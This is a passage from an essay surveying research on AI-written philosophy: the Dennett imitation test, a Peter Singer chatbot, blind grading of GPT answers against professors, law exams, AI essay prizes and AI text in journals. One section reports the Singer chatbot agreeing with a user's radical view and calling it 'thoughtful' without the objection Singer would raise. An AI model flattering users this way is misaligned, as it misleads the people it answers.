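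The experts went wrong on the free-will question in a different way. Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them up has free will, and that if you lost this ability, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven experts instead chose a blander answer from the model, that the question is huge and complex and that there are several kinds of freedom, including not being physically constrained. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist and this is a standard compatibilist point, so the answer fitted his views, but it would also have fitted those of most other compatibilists.

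Schwitzgebel thinks Dennett's answers had a wit and tightness that the model's lacked. Readers who commented on the results disagreed about those features. One thought the line about having a baby looked "tacked on by a computer glitch". Another had used the jokes in both answers to identify Dennett correctly. A third, who knew GPT-3's habit of drifting off topic, took the line about institutionalising people as a sure sign of the machine. These readers interpreted the same sentences according to what they expected from Dennett and GPT-3.

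### Clues that have little to do with philosophy

One blog reader who scored five out of ten realised towards the end that the real Dennett calls people he knows by their first names. This clue can't explain the experts' whole score. They did no better than 80% on any question, so even if first names fully explained their results on two questions, they would have averaged about 44% on the other eight, more than double the chance rate.

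Another clue of this kind appeared in one of the model's answers about free will, which referred to Dennett's 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year. The trimming rule may also have left clues, because the model's text stopped wherever it was cut, while Dennett chose where to end his answers and often ended with a joke. The free-will answer that 11 experts chose ends just after introducing its first example. The Prolific participants could have used these endings too but scored close to chance, so the clue can't have been very obvious.

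### Was the model copying?

When Schwitzgebel presented the results, some people objected that GPT-3 might have been repeating passages from Dennett's books almost word for word. If so, the experts who picked its answers would hardly have been mistaken, since Dennett had written them.

The team checked in two ways whether the model had copied its training texts. First, they added those texts to the collection of Turnitin, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism, and ran the model's answers through it. Turnitin found 5% overall similarity, below the 10–15% usually considered normal for original work, and none of the matches were with the training texts. The team then searched for identical strings of words in the answers and the training texts. They found five strings of seven words or more, and another sixteen of six words. The longest had 11 words, mostly the title of one of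 Dennett's books, and the rest were mainly stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as".

This is good evidence against word-for-word copying. It doesn't show that the ideas were new, and the answer about Brooks's robots suggests that some of them weren't. But a faithful imitation of a philosopher has to reuse his ideas, and Dennett presumably reused his own in his answers. A reader of the blog asked whether the team had checked how much Dennett's answers overlapped with his earlier work. That comparison would have been useful, because a philosopher who has written 15 books may repeat himself more than a model does.

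### Limits of the design

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The judges in this experiment saw only single paragraphs and couldn't ask about them, so Schwitzgebel insists that it was "not a Turing test". He has no doubt that the experts would soon have caught the model in a longer conversation. A paragraph leaves little room to develop an argument or answer an objection, which is where a weak understanding of a position tends to show.

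The number of machine answers could also have made the judges' task harder or easier. The model had four chances per question to produce an answer that sounded more like Dennett than his own did, and it succeeded on two questions. But some of its answers were so weak that an expert could dismiss them at once. One blog reader suggested that if an expert had first picked out the best quarter of the model's answers, the judges might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would have dropped but doubted that they would have dropped that far.

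Dennett was also an unusually good subject for imitation because he published so much in a recognisable style. The results may not apply to a philosopher who has written only a few technical papers. The team would have had much less text to train the model on, though judges would also have had less of the philosopher's writing to compare the answers with.

A more basic limit is that the experts judged how much the answers resembled Dennett's, but weren't asked how good they were. The team treated recognition as an indirect measure of quality, but a later study of fiction suggests that the two don't always go together. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), experts rated AI-written passages for quality and for how well they captured a particular author's style. The correlation between the two ratings (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.64 when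 the model was only prompted, and 0.39 when it was fine-tuned on the author's works. The researchers think that clichés and other signs of AI writing had led experts to give prompted passages lower ratings on both, and that fine-tuning removed these signs. The Dennett model was also fine-tuned, so its resemblance to him may be a fairly weak guide to the quality of its philosophy. To measure quality, researchers need to ask about it directly, as *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) did in its blind reviews.

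### What the experimenters and Dennett made of it

The experimenters drew modest conclusions. Schwitzgebel told Vice, "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," and wrote that it "by no means follows" from the results that the model thinks like a philosopher. But he found it striking that a program could produce new sentences that experts often took for Dennett's, and he thought machines might soon write things that give philosophers new ideas.

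Dennett thought that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views badly wrong, and that he would happily endorse a few of the best. His opinion adds to the scores because he judged whether the answers stated his views correctly, while the experts guessed where they came from. He also told Vice that GPT-3 was "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and called for laws against some uses of such systems.

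Dennett's worry grew over the following year. In a 2023 article in The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes, he argued that governments must outlaw "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for human. He told Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) that the most pressing danger was the destruction of trust. Drawing on Dennett's memoir, John Danaher suggests on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that seeing a model imitate him may have added to Dennett's worry. If so, the Prolific participants' scores were probably more alarming than the experts'. Most people who come across an AI imitation of a philosopher online won't be specialists in that philosopher's work, and the Prolific participants did little better than chance even though they knew that four of every five answers came from a machine.

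### A chatbot that imitates Peter Singer

Another way to test an imitation's fidelity is to ask the philosopher it imitates. In December 2024 the philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed Peter Singer AI, a chatbot that speaks as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, and then asked Singer what he thought of its answers. Sankalpa Ghose had built the chatbot with Singer's cooperation. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a library of Singer's writings and interviews and gives them to a language model to use in its reply.

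*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) printed the interview with Singer's comments. Most of the interview concerns whether scientists may experiment on a tiny roundworm that might be able to feel. Häyry thought the conversation was like talking to Singer in real life, except that the chatbot kept asking him questions and was somewhat more evasive on difficult issues. Singer agreed, and said that nothing in the answers was really wrong. He was puzzled that the chatbot had brought up the precautionary principle, which he thinks utilitarians shouldn't treat as an independent principle, but Häyry had asked about precaution in his first question.

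Singer's more serious criticisms were that the chatbot was less ready than he is to state a firm opinion and less likely to argue back. When Häyry described himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and said that humanity should peacefully die out, the chatbot called his perspective "thoughtful and radical" and asked about practical steps. Singer would have objected that negative utilitarianism forbids giving one person a pinprick even if this would make billions of people much happier. People read Singer for objections like this, so an imitation that leaves them out lacks some of his philosophy as well as some of his manner.

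Ghose had instructed the chatbot to always be friendly, which he defends in *Is that what I think like?* as an artistic choice, comparing the chatbot to a portrait. He also reports that Singer had earlier found the chatbot's views accurate but its writing less direct than his own, and had objected to the word "delves", which Singer never uses. Banning a word is easy, but getting a chatbot to disagree with people at the right moments is harder, because it has to detect when something they said is mistaken.

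After Häyry pressed the chatbot to be more cautious about the roundworms, its answer became more cautious than Singer himself wanted. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry wonders whether Singer should have the last word, or whether his published works might support the chatbot's answer. If they do, this would be like the robot question, with the chatbot closer to the books and the philosopher closer to his current opinion. But the chatbot's tendency to agree with people is a simpler explanation.

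These judgments are also weaker evidence than the Dennett scores. Häyry knew he was talking to a chatbot, Singer had helped to make it, and neither had to tell its answers from real ones. Others reached different verdicts. In *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher*, a post on an Inter-American Development Bank website, interviewers asked Singer and the chatbot the same questions and found their answers "strikingly aligned". Warburton, in *Everyday Philosophy*, found the chatbot unconvincing because its tone was hectoring and evangelical, which is nearly the opposite of Singer's complaint. These people had different conversations with the chatbot, and a single interview can't show how it usually behaves.

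### No repeat with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Dennett test with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the best-known figures on recognising AI-written philosophy are for a model several generations old. Newer models would probably do better, but it is hard to guess how much better from other fields, where results vary widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognising AI-made content, includes one study in which 60 trainee teachers were right about student essays 49.9% of the time, and another in which two readers of applications to a physical therapy programme identified the AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

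Perhaps the closest recent study concerns game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. In *Turing Test*, 67 students who had taken a course in the subject tried to tell problems written by professors from problems written by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. They were right 50.9% of the time. This is almost exactly the Dennett experts' score, but the students had only two options to choose from, so by the know-or-guess calculation they knew the answer about 2% of the time. When the researchers pooled all 2,680 verdicts, they found a faint difference between the two sources, which came from the solutions to the problems. Students who had seen the solutions and felt at least fairly confident were right 53.4% of the time.

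Researchers have also run the kind of conversation that the Dennett test left out. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, people who chatted for up to 15 minutes judged GPT-5 to be human 59% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. However, most of them made small talk about daily life and feelings, whereas an expert on Dennett would presumably ask about Dennett. Schwitzgebel had also recommended a judge who knows how chatbots work and can look for their weaknesses.

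An updated test would work better with a living philosopher whose answers were kept private until the judges had finished. Dennett died in 2024 and can't answer new questions, and his ten original answers have been online since 2022, so a current model may well have been trained on them.

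## Blind grading of AI and human philosophical answers

The Dennett experiment measured how well a model could imitate one philosopher. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, by Yibo Meng and three colleagues, tested whether a model's philosophy is any good. Philosophers graded answers from a model and from professors without knowing which were which. The test was repeated each year from 2023 to 2025 with a newer model, and in 2025 the model got higher marks than the professors. In yearly interviews, however, the graders grew more convinced that the machine wasn't really doing philosophy.

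### Questions meant to expose a machine

Meng and colleagues recruited two groups of Chinese-speaking philosophers through social media, one to grade answers and one to write the human answers. The 16 graders were aged 19 to 45. In 2023, nine were students, four were professors, two were independent scholars, and one was an editor. The 11 writers were all professors with doctorates, in fields from logic to aesthetics.

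Each year, every grader submitted at least two questions that they thought would best separate a human's answer from a machine's. The graders then reviewed one another's questions, revised them and removed duplicates. The final list included questions about defining a concept, constructing an argument, interpreting a text, and defending or revising a position. Each professor answered one randomly assigned question. The model answered all of them, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third.

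The graders also wrote the marking scheme, which had six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality. Each had a five-point scale that described what an answer needed for each score. Letting the graders set both the questions and the criteria is the study's best feature, because they couldn't later object that the test favoured the AI by relying on someone else's idea of philosophy.

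### What the graders awarded

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

The professors' average rose by almost half a point, although the same 11 people wrote the answers every year. Perhaps they got better at the task, or the graders set easier questions or marked more generously. More generous marking would also explain some of the model's 1.5-point gain. The difference between the model and the professors within each year is a safer measure, and it moved by about half a point in the model's favour both times.

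In 2025 the model was ahead on every criterion:

| Criterion | GPT-4.5 | Professors | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The overall scores match the plain average of these six, so clarity counted as much as depth. Counting only depth and originality would reduce the model's lead from 0.44 points to 0.3. Its lead on originality was the smallest but also the most surprising, because the graders had insisted in their interviews that originality was uniquely human.

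A mark for originality is hard to interpret. A 22-year-old student may find an idea original that a specialist would recognise from a well-known paper. Graders who read answers one at a time can also miss a lack of variety. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays that people and language models had written for public debates. The models followed one rebuttal with another about half as often as people did, and went straight from a rebuttal to a proposal about twice as often. A reader might find one such essay original and notice the pattern only after reading twenty of them.

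### What the graders said in interviews

In 2023 most of the graders resisted the idea of using AI in philosophy. A professor of aesthetics recalled dismissing ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most had used AI and found it useful for limited tasks. One saved a lot of time by having it sort through philosophers' definitions of the sublime, but said she still had to do the real comparison and analysis herself.

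By 2025 the graders had moved on to whether a machine could understand philosophy at all. A professor of metaphysics said that it could analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself", the reality that Kant thought lies beyond all possible experience, but couldn't feel cut off from that reality as people do when life frustrates them. The graders' opinions of AI's philosophical abilities, recorded in a questionnaire, improved between 2023 and 2024 but fell in 2025, when they marked the model's answers higher than the professors'.

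A master's student challenged the model's case for free will with a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that derives an absurd consequence from a position. He reported that the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory as filler. He also thought that a profound answer questions the premises of the question, while the model's answers always stayed within the framework it was given. A doctoral student had said in 2024 that the model's apparently new ideas came from combining concepts that don't often appear together.

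### Moving goalposts, or a better account of philosophy

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that the graders may have been "defensive" and changed their standards, deciding that philosophy requires lived experience because the machine had started to do well at everything else. Meng and colleagues prefer a kinder explanation, that working with AI made the graders think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human, such as judging what matters and being willing to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

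Meng and colleagues also seem to have shifted their emphasis from the marking scheme to the graders in explaining the mismatch. In the 2025 version of the study, they suggested that the scheme had failed to capture things philosophers value, such as the courage to commit to a view. In the version they published in the proceedings of a group of 2026 workshops on user interfaces, which Weinberg quotes, they call the mismatch a "failure of expectation calibration", meaning that people held on to their beliefs about AI as the marks they gave it improved.

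Which explanation is better depends on the complaint. The professor of metaphysics could give a machine's answer full marks for depth and still deny, without contradiction, that the machine has philosophical problems of its own. Similarly, a chess player can admire a computer's move without thinking the computer wants to win. Magnus (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives a related reason for separating the text from the activity of doing philosophy. He thinks philosophical writing and reading are partly about finding one's own position, so someone who defers to a language model is refusing to do philosophy. That could be true even if the model's essay were excellent.

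The complaint about splicing concerns the texts themselves, so if the model only combined concepts at random, graders who didn't know the source should have given it low marks for originality. The doctoral student made the complaint in 2024 about an older model, so it may be out of date. The master's student's complaint that the model never questions the framework is harder to reconcile with the marks, because he made it in the same year that the graders put the model ahead on depth. However, the averages don't show how he marked the answers himself, and he may have given the model twos while other graders marked it higher.

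His reductio is different again, because it concerns what happens when someone argues back. The graders marked written answers and could not challenge the writer, so the model could have earned its marks and still be bad at defending a position.

A future study could test the accusation that graders change their criteria once a model meets them. Before seeing any answers, graders would write down what they expect to find only in the human ones, then mark every answer for it. If the model did well and the graders immediately proposed a new requirement, Weinberg's less flattering explanation would look right. The actual graders had already come close to stating their expectations in advance when they wrote questions meant to expose the model.

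### Problems with the comparison

Many of the graders were students, who may be more impressed than specialists by a competent survey of the standard positions. More of the graders were students in 2023, when the professors won, than in 2025, when the model did. Some of the students had graduated by 2025, and the study's table of participants lists 14 remaining graders, including five professors and four students. (The text says that two people left in 2024 and two more in 2025, which would leave 12.) Still, most of the graders had less training than the professors whose answers they were marking.

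The small number of human answers is a bigger problem. Each professor wrote one a year, so each year's human average rests on just 11 answers. If a single professor had scored two points lower on originality, the professors' average would have fallen by 0.18, nearly as much as the model's lead on that criterion. The 2025 version includes no significance tests and describes the data analysis as ongoing. As a rough estimate, if individual answers typically scored 0.6 points above or below their group's average and the model answered about 25 questions, chance could easily shift the difference between the two averages by about 0.4 points in either direction. The model's overall lead in 2025 is about that large, and its lead in originality is well below that. The steady movement over three years is more convincing than any one year's result.

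The model and the professors also answered different sets of questions. Since the model answered the whole list, its average may include easy questions that no professor received. Comparing them only on questions that both answered would remove this problem.

The professors may also not have given their best answers. A logician could have received a question about interpreting a historical text, and participants were paid only 40 yuan a year, or about six US dollars. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about whether a student with a question would get a better short answer from GPT-4.5 or from a randomly chosen professor. It is much weaker evidence about how the model compares with a professor who has spent a year on a paper in her own field.

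The graders also knew that some of the answers came from a machine, and over three years they became much more familiar with AI. Some of them may have recognised its style and let that affect their marks. Asking them to guess the source of each answer after marking it would have shown how blind the grading was.

### Law professors and bar examiners

Law is a useful comparison because lawyers also have to weigh arguments, often without a single right answer. Stanford researchers asked 16 US law professors to write 40 typical questions from contracts courses, answer them, and then judge pairs of anonymous answers from people and language models. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), which reproduces the abstract, the professors made 2,918 comparisons, and the models' answers won 75.33% of the time on average. The professors also flagged 12.06% of their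 colleagues' answers as harmful, compared with 3.53% of the models'.

This is stronger evidence than the philosophy scores in some respects. All the graders were professors, and they made far more judgments. They also chose the better of two answers, which avoids graders becoming more generous from year to year. The researchers found that preferences were consistent across the professors, so a few enthusiasts for AI don't explain the result. They also report that the models performed about as well as the best human instructor. That comparison can't be made for philosophy from Meng and colleagues' averages, because a model that beats the average professor might still lose to the best one.

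But the professors were judging short answers meant to help a student on a contracts course, who needs a clear and complete explanation of settled law. Philosophy students need clear explanations too, but philosophers most admire colleagues who also contribute ideas of their own.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) hid the source more thoroughly. They set a mock bar exam in Thailand, in which 42 law students and eight language models answered the same three essay questions. The three examiners didn't know that any candidates were machines, so they had no reason to look for signs of one. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30, which was within the range of the students' scores but below the usual pass mark of 15. The best models may have done considerably better than this average, since the eight included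 both leading commercial systems and open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

The models did much better with American professors than with Thai examiners, but the languages, legal systems and models differed, so no single explanation is certain. One likely reason is that the Thai examiners had an official answer for each question that named the decisive sections of the legal code. A fluent essay that misses the decisive section can lose marks that a reader without the official answer might have given it. The Thai examiners also followed a published regulation under which an answer with the right conclusion but unusable reasoning gets at most one mark out of ten, while one with the wrong conclusion but good reasoning can get up to four.

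The examiners disagreed even under these rules. All three marked the same 15 answers, five to each question. The second question concerned a company director's authority and depended on an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion by citing the general rule without naming the section that contains the exception, and the regulation doesn't cover how to mark such an answer. One examiner gave these answers one or two marks out of ten, while the other two gave them between six and eight.

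Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Alpha was 0.75 for the ten answers to the other two questions and −0.34 for the five answers to this one. Over all 15 it was only 0.36 because the examiners disagreed where the rules gave no guidance, though they agreed well elsewhere.

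Philosophy has no rule for how much to deduct when someone defends free will without mentioning an important objection, so graders probably face gaps like this all the time. An average can hide the resulting disagreements. If three graders give an essay 1, 7 and 7, the average is 5, which none of them thinks it deserves. Meng and colleagues' average of 4.1 for depth could come from general approval, or from most graders giving fives while a few saw nothing deep.

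Replacing the human graders with language models might also hide such splits. The Stanford researchers say a language model judge can reliably extend their evaluation to new models. But when Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the same Thai answers, 22 of them scored the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. None consistently matched the strict examiner's marks. If the strict examiner had a point, a panel of these models would miss it and appear unanimous.

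### How much did polish help?

GPT-4.5's largest lead over the professors was 0.7 points for coherence, compared with 0.2 for originality. Its fluent writing could easily have raised its marks for depth and originality too, since graders who enjoy reading an answer may mark it more generously on everything else. The scores fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if the model really was much better at organising an answer and only slightly better at having ideas.

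Length is a related problem. In the Dennett experiment, Schwitzgebel's team cut the model's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's, but Meng and colleagues describe no such step. A model can add three more objections in a few seconds, while a professor who has made her main point may see no reason to continue. The longer answer will probably look more rigorous, and it may be more rigorous, but the comparison then partly reflects the professor's decision to stop writing.

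Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, scored 3,563 peer reviews of scientific papers for the quality of their reasoning. Reviews by AI agents scored higher than human ones, but the length of the reviews and where they had appeared explained most of the difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should distinguish whether a text has the form of analysis from whether it serves the purpose of analysis. A review can have numbered objections and careful qualifications and still miss the mistake in the paper. A model assigned the scores, so they don't show that philosophers would be swayed in the same way.

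Human experts can sometimes judge a text without being swayed by its fluency. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts in the relevant fields compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems and ranked the human ones first. A model judge reversed that ranking, giving the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. In chess, which uses the same scale, a player rated that far below an opponent would practically never win. The researchers think the model judge scored fluency as if it were quality. The experts may have been less swayed by the writing because they could check the reviews against papers they knew. A grader reading a short answer about free will has less to check it against.

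AI writing also seems to get worse in longer texts. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026), who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, calls AI writing "often atrocious" unless heavily revised. He describes reviewing a computer science paper, clearly written by AI, that inflated trivial details and put important information in one of its many appendices. GPT-4.5's average clarity score of 4.6 is consistent with his view, since short answers leave less room to overemphasize minor details. Strohmaier also says that models tend to dwell on minor technical points and that there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, although he expects AI to drive much philosophical research eventually. Full-length essays, like those that a jury of philosophers will judge for the *AI Philosophy Competition*, should make such weaknesses easier to see.

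Polish deserved some credit, however, because clarity and coherence were among the graders' criteria, and a muddled answer is worse than a clear one with the same content. But good writing may also have raised the model's marks for depth and originality. Researchers could test this by having an editor rewrite the professors' answers in clear prose of the same length as the model's, without adding ideas, and giving both sets to new graders. If the professors then matched the model's marks for depth and originality, their ideas had been as good as the model's all along. If the model kept its lead, it would be much harder to attribute its marks to style.

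## AI-written essays before prize juries and journal referees

Meng and colleagues' graders marked short answers, and it is easier to write one good page about free will than to sustain an argument for twenty. Philosophers mostly judge one another on whole essays, through prizes and journals, and both now have to deal with AI-written essays.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

In 2026 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell set up a competition for AI-written essays. They aim "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" in a way that philosophers can see for themselves (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by October 31. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give it some guidance, and each essay needed a report explaining how the entrant had produced it. The organisers named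 twelve judges, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and promised more. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

If these judges admire the winning essay, their verdict will be better evidence than Meng and colleagues' marks that a model can produce good full-length philosophy, at least with a person steering it. But it won't show how often a model does so. If one in every hundred of a model's essays is excellent, an entrant who has it write 200 has an 87% chance of getting at least one excellent essay. An entrant who can recognise that essay can submit it alone, and the judges will never see the other 199. The prize would then reward the entrant's taste as well as the model's ability. Entrants who describe their methods honestly should disclose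 this selection, so their methodology reports may be as informative as the essays.

The competition also has no human essays to compare with the AI ones. The winning essay will be better than the other AI essays, but it might still be worse than a decent graduate student's paper. The judges can say that an essay belongs in a good journal, but they know that a machine wrote most of it, which could make them more generous (because it is impressive that a machine can do this at all) or less. Mixing in ten unpublished essays by human philosophers, without labels, would have helped a lot.

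The rules also make it hard to find out what a model does without a person's help. An autonomous AI agent may enter, but it needs a "human custodian" who gives a real name and email address. In October an agent called Clips emailed Weinberg to say that it had written a 2,300-word essay and had nobody to submit it. Weinberg's first question was whether someone was playing a joke on him. The agent later argued that the competition could only show "what an AI does when a human vouches". That is an exaggeration, because a custodian may only upload the file. But according to its methodology note, the essay was written in a single session with no premises supplied by a person, and such an entry would be especially useful for measuring what a model can do alone.

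The choice of judges matters too. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, the philosopher Brian Leiter says the judges are good but thinks they lean towards "fairly technical areas of philosophy", where one might expect language models to do better. He jokes that if they find AI-assisted formal epistemology as good as the real thing, philosophy departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists. Formal epistemology uses probability theory and logic to study what people should believe, so an essay in the field may contain theorems, which a judge can check line by line.

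In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues that subjects such as beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions that a language model lacks. One reader replied that he didn't recognise formal philosophy in this description, because logic and parts of metaphysics are about proving things. Both could be right, in which case a prize for a technical essay would be weak evidence of how well models write about virtue. However, technical judges are the most likely to notice a bad proof in an elegant essay.

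### Ranking AI ideas against human ones

Jacob Pfau designed a test that does include human work. He described it in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Three judges who have studied philosophy each read summaries of four ideas. Three of the ideas come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an online reference work written by specialists, and are new to the judge. An AI generated the fourth. Each judge ranks the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with each one. The AI passes with a judge if its idea comes third or higher, and it passes the test if at least two judges pass it.

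This test is easy in one respect, because the AI's idea only has to avoid coming last. If the judges ranked the four ideas at random, each would pass the AI's idea three times in four, and the AI would pass the whole test about 84% of the time. At one point while the question was open, bettors put the AI's chance of passing at 15%. If the judges decide independently, that corresponds to each of them putting the AI's idea last about three times in four, so the bettors expected the AI's best idea to look clearly worse than ideas from an encyclopedia.

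The test is harder in other respects. Philosophers still discuss the ideas in the encyclopedia decades later, which is not true of the ideas in most published papers. The AI's idea must also be original, and nobody may prompt the model with ideas from the same subfield.

Pfau's use of summaries avoids a problem with Meng and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4.5's polished writing may have raised its marks for depth. Each summary is under a page, and Pfau planned to write them so that the source wasn't obvious, so a model gains little from fluent prose. But it also gets no credit for developing an idea over twenty pages or answering objections, which are large parts of a philosopher's job. Since Pfau would pick the AI ideas with the best chance of success, a pass would show what a model can do at its best, as a win in the essay competition would.

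The Marc Sanders Foundation may provide a comparison of whole essays. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that the foundation will offer two $20,000 prizes in philosophy of mind. The traditional prize forbids AI assistance. The new one, a one-time pilot, permits but does not require it, and entrants must remove anything from the essay that would reveal whether they used a model. They are on their honour to disclose their AI use and their prompts. Entries for both prizes are due at the end of February, and the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winning essays.

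Comparing the two winning essays will provide only weak evidence, because two essays are a tiny sample and different people will have entered each competition. A comparison within the new prize could be more useful. If some entrants use no AI, its judges will read human and AI-assisted essays together without labels, which doesn't happen in the Thornley and Goodsell competition. This requires philosophers who avoid AI to enter the new prize even though another competition offers them the same money. The foundation's definition of assistance is also very broad. It covers any contribution to an argument, distinction or objection, so an essay for which a model suggested one objection falls into the same category as an essay that a model wrote entirely.

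Such judging may also be getting harder to keep blind. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) discusses a preprint in which current models could often tell from a single text whether a person or an AI had written it. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the reviewer in 56% of private peer reviews. A judge could now ask such a model who or what wrote an essay.

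### How much AI text philosophers publish

Journals have already published a good deal of AI-generated text. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector over 11,954 papers published from 2021 to 2026 after noticing that much of what he was reading had "a distinct AI smell".

The detector, MELD, is a program trained on texts known to be human or AI-written. It splits a paper into words and pieces of words, compares each piece with patterns typical of people and of various AI models, and produces a score. Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022 to set the score above which a paper counts as AI-written, since ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022. For each of his sources, he chose the threshold at which MELD would wrongly flag 1% of these older papers. MELD's developers found that, at the same 1% false-positive rate, it caught 99.7% of the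 AI texts in their own test set.

If the detector still makes false alarms at that rate, they account for only about one of the twelve percentage points. But the rate may have risen, because philosophers who read a lot of AI text may have picked up some of its habits, which would lead the detector to flag papers they wrote themselves. Noichl also suspects that MELD is worse than the best commercial detector, Pangram, at detecting text from the newest models, which would make the estimate too low.

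A bigger question is what the 12% consists of. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes it as published philosophy that involves "some AI assistance". Noichl was looking for any text that a model had generated or reworked, so a philosopher who wrote every word in German and had ChatGPT translate it could count. The description of his main chart treats the 12% as a share of text, which could mean that models wrote nearly all of one paper in eight or a few paragraphs in almost every paper.

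The papers also vary in how hard they were to publish. Noichl took them from two well-respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large archives where philosophers post their work. The journals supplied 568 papers, so about 95% of his sample must have come from the archives. Some of those papers will have been through demanding journals and others through journals that accept nearly anything. Noichl says, though, that AI-generated text reaches "decent journals" fairly often.

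Philosophy doesn't seem unusual in this. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used Pangram to check papers from 13 major biomedical journals and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025, after almost none in 2021–2024. The two figures are probably similar by coincidence, since the detectors, years and counting methods differ. But a biologist who has a model write up an experiment still did the experiment, whereas it is much less obvious what a philosopher did when a model writes the paper.

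### An article that a journal published on purpose

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that its editors knew Claude had mostly written. The listed author, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and that Claude did the rest. He compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

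The editors had a reason besides quality to publish the article. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the journal hoped it would get people to ask questions about AI and scholarship, and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described its publication as an experiment. An editor who wants to start a debate may accept a paper that he would otherwise have sent back, so the publication doesn't prove that a model can write philosophy good enough for a top journal.

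The referees' opinions would be better evidence than the editor's decision if the referees didn't know about Claude's involvement. If they did know, they would have been judging the experiment as well as the argument. The published article mentions Claude only in the acknowledgments. Journals that hide authors' names usually remove acknowledgments from the copy that referees read, so referees wouldn't normally see a disclosure made there.

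Even if blind referees wrote enthusiastic reports, we would not know whether they had liked Claude's work or Goldstein's. Choosing a new and defensible thesis is often the hardest part of writing a philosophy paper, and Goldstein did that himself. He also corrected errors that might have led referees to reject the paper. Goldstein could have made the test more informative by submitting Claude's first full draft to one set of referees and the finished article to another, though few journals would agree to that.

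By August 24, after a short experiment, the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). Seth Lazar, an associate editor, justified the ban by saying that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This objection applies equally to brilliant and poor AI-written articles, so the ban doesn't show that the editors had come to think badly of Goldstein's article.

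### Floods of submissions

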